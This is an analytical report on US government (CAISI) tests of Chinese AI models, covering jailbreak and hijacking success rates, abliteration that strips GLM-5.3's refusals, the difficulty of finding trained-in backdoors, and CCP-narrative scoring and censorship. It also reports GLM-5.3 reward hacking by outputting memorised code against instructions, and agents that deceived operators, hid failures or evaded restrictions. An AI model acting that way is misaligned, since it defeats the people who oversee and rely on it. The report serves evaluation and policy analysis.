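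But attackers can also exploit the ambiguity. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, described hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source penetration testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Such tools have a legitimate use, which is to find a system's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission. The committee's account doesn't show whether the attacker had to get around any refusals.

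GLM-5.2 compared worst with the American models in biology. It answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail, with and without a jailbreak. CAISI does not grade answers for accuracy, so this shows only that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer, not that it knows more about dangerous biology.

For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported only that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the simulated network. The American models ran without their filters in that assessment, so its results can't be used to compare safeguards.

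### Filters on one side only

In the GLM-5.2 assessment's security and misuse tests, the American models (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus) kept their providers' filters, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 model had none. The biology results, in which GLM-5.2 answers more questions than Opus 4.8, therefore compare a model without filters with one that has them.

The argument for this set-up is that it tests the models as people encounter them. People can use Opus only through Anthropic or a licensed host, with whatever filters those companies run, whereas GLM-5.2 can be downloaded and comes with no filters. If CAISI had removed the filters from Opus, it would have measured the safety of a product the public can't get.

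Critics can reply that the set-up doesn't show which developer trained its model better, and that it ignores other ways of using a Chinese model. Many people use one through a hosting company, which may add its own filters, and companies that run a model themselves can add protection. Hartford recommends small "guard" models that check every prompt and answer. Ticong mentions a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained by Huawei and Zhejiang University, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

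Independent tests of DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 give a rough idea of how much added protection matters. They tried hijacking attacks on each model alone, then with added rules and markers that separate outside data from instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* reported these success rates for the attacks:

| Model | Alone | With rules and markers |
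|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 55% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 27% | 0% |

R1 was much weaker even when both models ran without the protections, so filters can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models. The protections lowered both attack success rates by roughly the same amount, 22 and 27 points, but that was enough to stop every attack on o1-preview. The ratio between the two rates therefore went from about three to infinity, while the gap in percentage points hardly changed. This is another reason to be careful with headline figures such as "12 times".

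A developer's own hosted service doesn't necessarily add much protection either. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but their jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. CAISI would probably not have found strong safeguards in this model even if it had tested the hosted version.

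CAISI's set-up seems right for misuse but less suitable for hijacking. A person who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 will run it without filters, so CAISI should test it that way. But a company worried about hijacking wants protection, and a test without any measures the risk to a company that takes no precautions. CAISI could also run all the models with the same freely available filter, to show what a careful company can expect. And it could run the American models with their system-level filters off, as it did for the ability tests in the same assessment, to show how much of the difference comes from training.

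### Why open-weight results are a lower bound

CAISI's misuse results for open-weight models are a lower bound because CAISI tried only prompts, and someone with the weights can also edit the model. If prompts alone get harmful answers 20% of the time, a determined attacker's rate may be close to 100%. Results for closed models are closer to the real risk because outsiders can't edit the weights, and the provider can block a jailbreak or a customer once it notices.

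On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reported the tests in Japan. GLM-5.3 took part in harmful work in 64% of cases with one simple prompting technique and in 92% with another. It did so in 100% of cases after Anthropic weakened its refusals by abliteration, which edits the weights. The three rates come from different test conditions, so they don't form a single scale, but a tester who had stopped at the first technique would have considerably underestimated the risk.

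Modifying GLM-5.3's weights took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost about $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused only 2–3% of harmful requests on two public benchmarks and 12% on a third. It did as well as before on science tests, and its scores on some hacking tests fell by only a few per cent. Anybody can copy the modified weights, so only one person has to pay for the modification.

Anthropic also reported that Claude, with its safeguards on, did none of the harmful work under the same conditions. This comparison is one-sided in the same way as CAISI's, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The reported cost of removing the refusals is easier to trust because anyone with the weights and the money can check it.

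Other results for GLM-5.3 agree with Anthropic's. The security company Irregular tested Z.ai's official release, which refused none of the offensive tasks, according to Help Net Security. CAISI reached its own verdict on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to ITmedia, but the known accounts of it cover only hacking ability. CAISI does not appear to have published hijacking or refusal results for any Chinese model since GLM-5.2, apart from the finding on Kimi K3.

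A lower bound still shows how easily someone without money or expertise can misuse a model, and such people may far outnumber those who can edit weights. But it is a poor way to rank open-weight models by how easily a well-equipped attacker could misuse them. GLM-5.2's good refusals on the 30 hacking requests would make little difference to an attacker with the resources to remove them.

### Backdoors

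The Action Plan asked CAISI to look for backdoors, but its published findings on Chinese models don't appear to include a test for them. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes its security and misuse tests in detail, none of which is for backdoors. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation covers ability and cost, and the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation covers ability, censorship and adoption. The Kimi K3 assessment and the known accounts of CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.3 cover hacking. NIST's list of findings from September 2025 doesn't mention backdoors either, and Hartford, whose essay responds to the full report, says the report contains no evidence of any.

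Hartford goes further and argues that there is nothing to fear. He invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights themselves, watch the network traffic, and see that the model sends nothing out. This is a fair answer to the claim that a downloaded model secretly reports to China, because weights are numbers and can't contact anyone by themselves. But the test wouldn't reveal a backdoor trained into the model's behaviour, which is the greater concern with a language model. A model with such a backdoor might write slightly insecure code for one organisation and normal code for everybody else. If the model runs an agent with access to email, it could also send data out through the agent's tools.

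Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a behaviour like this. If the backdoor's trigger appears in one of every million inputs, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of hitting it, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer. Hijacking tests don't help much, because they use instructions that any attacker could write, whereas only the person who planted a backdoor knows its trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly found in November 2026 that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It also noted that companies adapt and rename models and build them into other products, so a planted behaviour could spread to places where nobody knows the model's origin.

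Testers could do better than random inputs by guessing what someone planting a backdoor would care about. They could give a model the same coding task many times, changing only the customer's name, the language or the date, and compare the quality of the code. Open weights make this easier because testers can run the model as often as they like without the developer knowing. In this respect, Hartford is right that a local model is easier to audit than a cloud service. However, nobody can yet reliably detect a model's hidden behaviours by inspecting its weights, so finding nothing would make a backdoor less likely but would not rule one out.

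The government may have secretly tested Chinese models for backdoors. Lutnick limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, but other agencies can run classified ones, and the House report has a classified annex. The public record does not show that Chinese models contain backdoors, or that CAISI has looked for them and found none.

The Action Plan also mentioned "other malicious behavior", and some published evidence shows models disobeying their users. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly output it anyway to reach the right answer, Help Net Security reported. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, where a model gets the expected result by breaking the rules of the task. That is a reason to be careful about giving the model more freedom, but it doesn't suggest that anyone planted the behaviour. According to The Straits Times, Reuters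 had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations by September that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control by itself, though agents at American companies had done so.

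## Tests for Communist Party narratives and censorship

CAISI's two assessments from 2025 also measured how often Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DeepSeek's models repeated them about four times as often as American models, and Kimi K2 Thinking repeated them much more often in Chinese than in English. Independent researchers have found similar behaviour, and some report far higher figures than CAISI, largely because they also count refusals and evasive answers.

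### How CAISI scores an answer

The Action Plan ordered this testing on 23 July 2025, but officials had already started something similar. On 10 July, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported that the State and Commerce departments were putting a standard set of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English. *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, the original Reuters story as carried by The Standard, reported that the officials recorded whether a model engaged with each question and, if so, how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its own test may have grown out of this one, but neither article mentions CAISI.

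Daily Security Review reported that CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI checked each answer against a list of Communist Party narratives, which NIST called "inaccurate and misleading", to see which ones it repeated. CAISI probably used AI models to grade the answers, as it does for free-text answers in other tests.

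In December, CAISI named the result the "CCP alignment score" and described it as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. The natural reading is:

score = average over all questions of (talking points the answer agrees with ÷ talking points listed for that question)

Suppose CAISI asks three questions and lists four talking points for each. If the answers agree with two, none and one of those points, the percentages are 50, 0 and 25, and the score is 25%.

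Only listed talking points can raise the score, so it matters a lot who wrote the list. NIST's announcement says that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but not whether any of them worked on this one. It also doesn't say who judged the narratives inaccurate or whether people checked the grading. CAISI's December page refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method.

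Neither page includes a sample question, but one in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* gives an idea of what such a test involves. Reporters asked Alibaba's Qwen model whether there are forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China. Qwen answered that there are none, and that Xinjiang has "vocational skills education and training centers". A grader would probably mark two talking points in that answer, the denial and the official description of the sites. CBS News contrasted the answer with findings by human rights organisations, governments and international bodies that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs have worked in factories against their will.

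### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

NIST's headline figure, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives as American ones, doesn't show how common those narratives were. Ticong reported that DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. If each model answered all 190 questions once, V3.1 repeated Party narratives in about 10 English answers and 23 Chinese ones, compared with four to six for an American model.

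V3.1 averages 8.5% across the two languages, about 3.4 times the American rate. NIST's ratio of four covers all three DeepSeek models, and R1-0528 may have raised it, since CAISI later named that model the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

The difference in Chinese is too large to be chance. With 190 questions, the standard error of a 12% rate is about 2.4 points, and the gap of 9 or 10 points from the American models is well over three times that. The gap in English is only two or three points, which by the same calculation is little more than one standard error. On these figures, V3.1 might be no worse than an American model for someone who uses it only in English.

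V3.1's rate in Chinese was more than double its rate in English, though DeepSeek's models may well have scored above the American ones in both languages. Some press accounts missed the difference between languages. iHLS reported that DeepSeek's behaviour was consistent in English and Chinese, and Daily Security Review concluded that the bias didn't depend on the language.

The effect of language was much clearer in the December results. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also tested GPT-5, Qwen3-Next-80B, R1 and R1-0528 on the same questions. In Chinese, R1-0528's answers agreed with about as many talking points as Kimi's.

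CAISI enlarged both the set of questions and the list of narratives before it tested Kimi, and it warned that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The difference between V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% therefore doesn't show that censorship doubled.

The evidence on whether Chinese models are becoming more censored is mixed. The memo that Reuters saw in July 2025 described more signs of censorship in each new version. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528, released in May 2025, was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version up to then, with answers that often resembled official statements. But CAISI ranked R1-0528 as more censored than V3.1, which DeepSeek released that August, so the tightening did not continue with every release.

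### Refusing, leaving out and asserting

CAISI labels its chart of these scores "higher is more censored", but the score measures agreement with talking points, which a censored model may not express. CBS News found that Qwen often refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and reminds the user that questions should comply with the law. Such a refusal contains no listed narrative, so under CAISI's definition it would presumably score zero, the same as a frank and accurate account.

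Counting refusals as zero agreement can give very different models the same score. For example, a model that answers every question and agrees with 12% of the talking points on average would score 12%. A model that refuses 40% of the questions and agrees with 20% of the talking points in the rest would also score 12%, because 0.6 × 20% = 12%. The State and Commerce officials had avoided this problem by recording engagement and agreement separately. CAISI could do the same by publishing each model's refusal rate next to its score.

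Omissions are harder to measure than refusals because the grader has to know what a good answer would have included. Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine. According to UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, the model acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A grader could catch the added sentence if it was on a list of Party narratives, but would need a list of the facts a good answer should include to catch the omissions.

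Models can also steer users without stating anything false. The same newsletter describes how Moonshot's Kimi, when asked to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, pointed the user to an initiative linked to Hong Kong and the mainland. The researchers who found this called it "soft propaganda".

A false assertion is probably worse than a refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but Qwen's confident denial of the camps gives an uninformed reader no reason to keep looking.

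### What independent studies count

Independent tests of Chinese models count different things, which explains much of the spread in their results.

Promptfoo, an AI security company, published an early censorship test in January 2025. Webster explains in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that the company collected prompts on subjects the CCP was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. DeepSeek R1 rejected about 85% of them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

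A 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* is more useful for comparing countries because it tested Chinese models and others on the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports the study's refusal rates as 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the others in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate, according to Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* (2026).

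The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's Czech report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) says that only 17–41% of the answers were balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

| Test | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
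| CAISI, September 2025 | 190 | Party narratives | V3.1: 5% in English, 12% in Chinese; American models: 2–3% |
| CAISI, December 2025 | an enlarged set | Party narratives | Kimi K2 Thinking: 7% in English, about 26% in Chinese |
| Promptfoo, January 2025 | 1,156 | Refusals | DeepSeek R1: about 85% |
| *PNAS Nexus*, 2026 | 145 | Refusals | Chinese models: 30–60%; others: 0–3% |
| Aleph Alpha, September 2026 | 967 topics | Balanced answers | Chinese models: 17–41% |

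These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into censorship, because the researchers chose sensitive questions. Promptfoo went furthest, choosing prompts it expected DeepSeek to reject. The most reliable evidence here comes from comparing Chinese and other models on the same questions, and the differences are in the same direction as those CAISI found.

The newest test also suggests that Chinese models differ a lot from each other. In October 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported that Vals AI, a benchmarking company, had asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. Some questions were factual, while others asked for opinions or moral judgements. Vals AI also varied what it told the models about the user and ran them with and without an agent program. It rated the answers from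 −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Some Chinese models openly criticised their government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. One answer doesn't show how the model usually behaves, but this one differs greatly from Qwen's answer about the camps.

### Effects outside Chinese politics

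CAISI's questions were about China, so they could miss distortions on other subjects. CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Some of the Chinese models often recited China's official positions instead of answering about the country in question, sometimes without mentioning that country.

Estonia's intelligence service has also warned that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" in answers about Estonia's security, as quoted by CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy. CEPA describes an audit by the nonprofit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which found that content controls in DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi reach well beyond China's domestic concerns.

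Political sensitivity may affect how well a model writes code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when its instructions contained no sensitive terms. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CBS News reported that the consultancy Booz Allen also found many more vulnerabilities in Qwen's code after telling the model that the project was for the US government.

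These experiments vary the customer and keep the task the same, as a search for a backdoor would, but they don't show that anyone planted one. A model that has learned to treat Tibet as a dangerous subject may write worse code whenever the word appears. That is bad for a company using the code whether or not anyone intended it, and CAISI's test of narratives would not detect it.

### Law, training data and tuning

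Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to censor their models. Rules from 2023 require any model offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to Free Press Journal. Realtid's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, a Swedish article, reports that to comply in 2024, developers had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models' answers were safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models had to refuse. About half of the questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party.

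A model can also pick up Party narratives from its training data without anyone intending it. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 found that two Claude models and two OpenAI systems were far more likely to agree with Beijing when asked in Chinese than in English. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI* explains that state-run sources produce much of the Chinese text online, while Beijing's English propaganda is a small share of the much larger amount of English text. This could explain some of the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese and English scores.

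Training data probably doesn't explain most of it. The American models scored only 2–3% in CAISI's 2025 test, compared with 12% for V3.1 in Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese developer may train on more Chinese text than OpenAI does. But few web pages answer a question about history with a reminder to obey the relevant laws, as Qwen did. That reminder reads like something a developer taught the model during tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

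Researchers can test this more directly by trying to get the suppressed facts out of a model. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* proposes Chinese models as natural test cases for such techniques because they refuse questions, downplay events or state falsehoods on subjects the CCP considers sensitive. If a model describes the Tiananmen massacre accurately under one kind of prompt and denies it under another, the facts were in its training data and tuning probably suppressed them. CAISI could also compare a tuned model with its untuned version where the developer has published both. CAISI has reported neither kind of test.

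American developers' choices affect political answers too. A July 2026 study by Meta's independent Oversight Board found that American models were less willing to criticise authoritarian governments than democratic ones, according to The Gold Report. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against President Trump and King Charles but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, citing safety. The study's leader, Nicolas Suzor, attributed this partly to a feature meant to protect users who could go to prison for insulting a head of state. A model can therefore protect an authoritarian leader from criticism without its developer intending to.

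### Downloaded, hosted and retrained models

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so its scores reflect the model itself and not any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. People who use a Chinese company's app may therefore encounter more censorship than CAISI measured, and people who download the weights still encounter some.

Developers who build on a Chinese model can try to train the censorship out, with mixed results. In the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, testers consistently found that these developers "struggled to remove" the political guidance. The San Francisco AI lab CTGT had more success with distillation. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an answer from one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. The answer from the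 model CTGT distilled from it was that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

Realtid describes the same research more pessimistically, as evidence that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its censorship, though it notes that the censorship didn't always carry over in full. Both accounts could be true if distillation removes only some of the bias, which would mean that buyers can't judge a product by the score of the Chinese model it is based on. According to CBS News, the Israeli security startup Hirundo says it can remove Qwen's bias and plans to release a "Westernized" version. Hirundo has a commercial interest in this claim, which evaluators could test by running the original and modified models on the same questions.

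### Should a government score political speech?

The main objection to CAISI's test, and a serious one, is that a government agency decided which political statements are inaccurate. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that wrote about the DeepSeek results on its blog, regards this as an editorial judgement and points out that outsiders have trouble verifying benchmarks that CAISI developed with other federal agencies. The blog is a weak source on testing methods, and its complaint that CAISI gave no method may be unfair, since CAISI refers readers to a section of the full report for the method.

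The government also has an interest in the result. The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in July 2025 said that the department might publish its evaluations to raise the alarm about slanted AI tools from a rival country. An agency with that aim could choose the questions on which Chinese models do worst, even if it scored every answer honestly.

CAISI's defenders can reply that many of the disputed statements concern facts rather than American opinions. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a buyer may reasonably want to know that a model denies it. China also openly controls what its models say. Asked about the memo, a Chinese embassy spokesman didn't deny the censorship and described an AI governance system "with distinct national characteristics". Researchers at universities and outside the United States have found the same general pattern, so the finding doesn't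 depend on Washington's list.

This reply works less well for talking points that aren't simply factual. For example, the memo counted support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea as alignment with Beijing. Other governments also claim territory there, and an answer that takes China's side isn't false in the way that denying the Tiananmen killings is. Calling it "inaccurate" would treat an American foreign policy position as the standard of accuracy. Vals AI is more open about the viewpoint its score assumes. Its definition of a pro-China lean includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

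The test also covers only one party's narratives, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is neutral. Reuters' article on the memo mentioned that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had recently begun endorsing Hitler after Musk announced changes to it, but Grok could have done well on CAISI's test at the time. The plan's language about "American values" made some observers uneasy for similar reasons, although Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25*, a newsletter on Chinese media and AI, described the plan's research on CCP talking points as worthy of attention.

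No law currently penalizes a high score, but the Federal Trade Commission is considering a rule that would make AI companies disclose when they have programmed a political or ideological bias into their products, according to The Gold Report. If regulators enforced such a rule, they would need a way to measure bias, and a government list of false narratives would then have legal consequences.

CAISI could answer much of the objection without giving up the test. It could publish the list with the evidence against each narrative, report factual claims separately from contested political ones, and let outside scholars choose the questions. It might still keep some questions private so that developers couldn't simply train their models to avoid the listed statements.

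### No published test since December 2025

None of the 2026 assessments of Chinese models tests for Party narratives or censorship. The CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2 give no reason for omitting political questions. The Kimi K3 assessment omitted them because the hosting setup restricted UK AISI and CAISI to hacking tests.

The Action Plan's instruction to test for censorship still stands, as far as anyone knows. CAISI may have run the test and kept the results private, as the plan allows, or it may have assigned its few staff to work on hacking risks, which became a more urgent concern in 2026. Rerunning the questions would have taken fairly little effort, because CAISI already had them and both models were on its own servers.

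CAISI's most recent public scores are for models from 2025. They don't show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is more or less censored than R1-0528, or whether GLM-5.2 answers as openly as GLM-5.3 Flash did in Vals AI's example. Buyers who want to know have to rely on private testers, whose definitions of bias differ from CAISI's and from each other's.

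## Use of Chinese models and the official response to the findings

The Action Plan asked CAISI to track the adoption of foreign models, but CAISI published only a little download data in 2025 and none in its 2026 assessments. Other evidence shows that several well-known American companies rely on Chinese models, but nobody has a good estimate of how many American companies do. Officials and lawmakers have drawn broader conclusions from CAISI's results than CAISI did, and most restrictions on Chinese models have no known connection to its tests.

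### What download counts show

In September 2025 NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Ticong gives the rise as more than 1,000%. NIST's announcement has no absolute numbers, and the percentage depends heavily on the starting point. A developer that goes from 1 million downloads to 11 million has grown by 1,000%, while one that goes from 20 million to 40 million has grown by only 100% but gained twice as many downloads. DeepSeek probably started low, because it released R1, the model that made it famous, in January.

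CAISI avoided this problem in December by comparing models at the same age. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at that point, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to CAISI. These figures imply that gpt-oss, an American model, had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, although R1 got far more attention in Washington. Size may partly explain gpt-oss's lead over Kimi K2 Thinking, which needs a server, while the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop.

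Downloads are a poor measure of use, partly because they leave out everyone who uses a model through a website, an app or a hosting company. The Nightly's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after releasing Kimi K3, because the model had "received far more love than we expected". Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so Kimi K3 had no official downloads even though it had more customers than the company could serve.

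Download counts for an original model also don't include its derivatives, the modified versions that other developers release under new names. Daily Security Review reported that CAISI observed in 2025 that, by some measures, modified Chinese models in public collections outnumbered the contributions of the major American providers combined.

Automated systems distort the figures in the other direction, by inflating them. A test system that fetches a fresh copy of a model 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month, even if no customer sees the output, while a company that downloads the model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds only one. Winsome Marketing similarly argued that download numbers can't show whether people chose DeepSeek's R1 because it was competitive or because it was free and good enough.

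### Chinese models in American companies

The best evidence from 2026 on the use of Chinese models concerns individual companies. In April the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American firms' use of these models. The main concern was a remark by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

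The investigation confirmed that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main proprietary model on a base model from Moonshot. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. These details come from *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak about the committees' final report in November. Hugging Face's figures don't count programmers who use Cursor, and those programmers may never learn that the underlying model came from Beijing.

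The chairmen accepted that companies have ordinary commercial reasons for these choices. Their letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), listed competitive ability, lower costs and greater customisation. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model.

Estimates of the share of American firms using Chinese models are much weaker. Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick in July that "nearly 80%" of American startups build applications on Chinese models. He cited a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He doesn't explain in the letter how the estimate was made, or whether it covers all startups or only those that use open-weight models. For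 example, if a quarter of startups use open-weight models and 80% of those choose Chinese ones, then 20% of all startups use Chinese open-weight models.

The figure also counts a startup that tried Qwen for one minor feature the same as one whose whole product runs on it. House Homeland Security Committee investigators, who had company documents, concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy but that much of this use was hard to track. That seems about as much as the evidence supports. The three companies in the investigation can't show how common the practice is, since at least one of them attracted attention because it used a Chinese model. Generalising from them would repeat the error Qian criticises in American debate about China's AI, mistaking "examples as the whole landscape".

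### What officials concluded from the tests

Lutnick's statement in September 2025 combined CAISI's measurements with a policy judgement. His claim that "American AI dominates" overstated the benchmark scores. He also said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which went well beyond what CAISI tested. CAISI had evaluated three models from one Chinese developer and no other foreign models, so its results are not evidence about French models, for example.

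Whether DeepSeek's models are dangerous also depends on how a company uses them. CAISI's hijacking results should worry a company whose agent reads incoming email, but they matter much less to one that uses the model to sort its own old documents. In the same announcement, NIST was more careful than the secretary, writing that the security and censorship problems "may pose a risk".

CAISI's full report had stronger qualifications. CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general" and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as quoted by MeriTalk. Taken literally, the disclaimer about superiority contradicts Lutnick's summary, but it looks like standard legal caution and CAISI's main findings do rank models, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The admission about limitations is more useful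 to readers who saw only Lutnick's statement.

NIST's announcement lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind American models, but it also reports that DeepSeek had contributed to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models. Both can be true if DeepSeek's share was small but growing quickly.

CAISI did not quote Lutnick on its later pages about Chinese models, and several of the findings there fit poorly with his claim of dominance. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking's release signalled "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector". In May 2026 it titled its cost comparison "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability". In July it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, ahead of every American one, and potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models. These models still trail the American frontier by months, but a politically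 motivated office would have had little reason to publish such findings so plainly.

By July 2026 the political message had changed too. The day after Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the Chinese advance "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". He blamed politicians for banning data centres, adding state regulations and proposing that federal agencies approve frontier models in advance, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Six days later UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the best American models. Sacks was reacting to Kimi's general abilities, so this finding doesn't refute him, but it shows that the first impression was incomplete.

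Lutnick used a weak Chinese model to argue against buying Chinese models, and Sacks used a strong one to argue against regulating American companies. CAISI's tests can't settle either question because they don't measure whether a particular company should accept a higher risk of hijacking in exchange for a cheaper model, or whether a state law slowed an American developer.

### Bans on government use

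The Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other federal agencies have blocked it internally, according to Cotton. A Department of Homeland Security order bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, Yeni Şafak reported. Neither the Pentagon's rule nor the order has a known link to CAISI's tests.

These bans name only DeepSeek, so a contractor could obey them and still use another Chinese model. Cotton wrote that major defence contractors write software for the Pentagon with Cursor, whose agent is based on Kimi, a Chinese model. He asked Lutnick to support extending the prohibitions to more Chinese models and barring contractors across the government from using them.

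Although Lutnick is responsible for CAISI, Cotton didn't cite its work in his letter. CAISI had published its GLM-5.2 assessment 12 days before the letter's date and its Kimi K3 assessment six days before, but Cotton's footnotes cite press reports, the commission's paper and research by the consultancy Booz Allen. One likely reason is that he was worried about insecure code and backdoors, and CAISI has published no tests for either.

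CAISI's influence is much clearer on the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Axios reported in *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* that Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said he hoped the September 2025 evaluation would "encourage more bipartisan support" for the bill. The bill already existed, and the evaluation gave its supporters new evidence. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed existing warnings, and called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids".

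### The House report of November 2026

The two House committees' report of 20 November develops the Huawei comparison at length. The House Intelligence Committee warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

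The comparison works well for cost, since replacing a model after years of use would be expensive, but less well for security. A developer has no continuing connection to a model that runs on someone else's servers, so it can't switch the model off or change it remotely. The committee's point about licences partly answers this objection, because a company could keep the version it has but might lose access to later ones. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

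The committees made 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak. They want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. A congressional report can't impose these measures.

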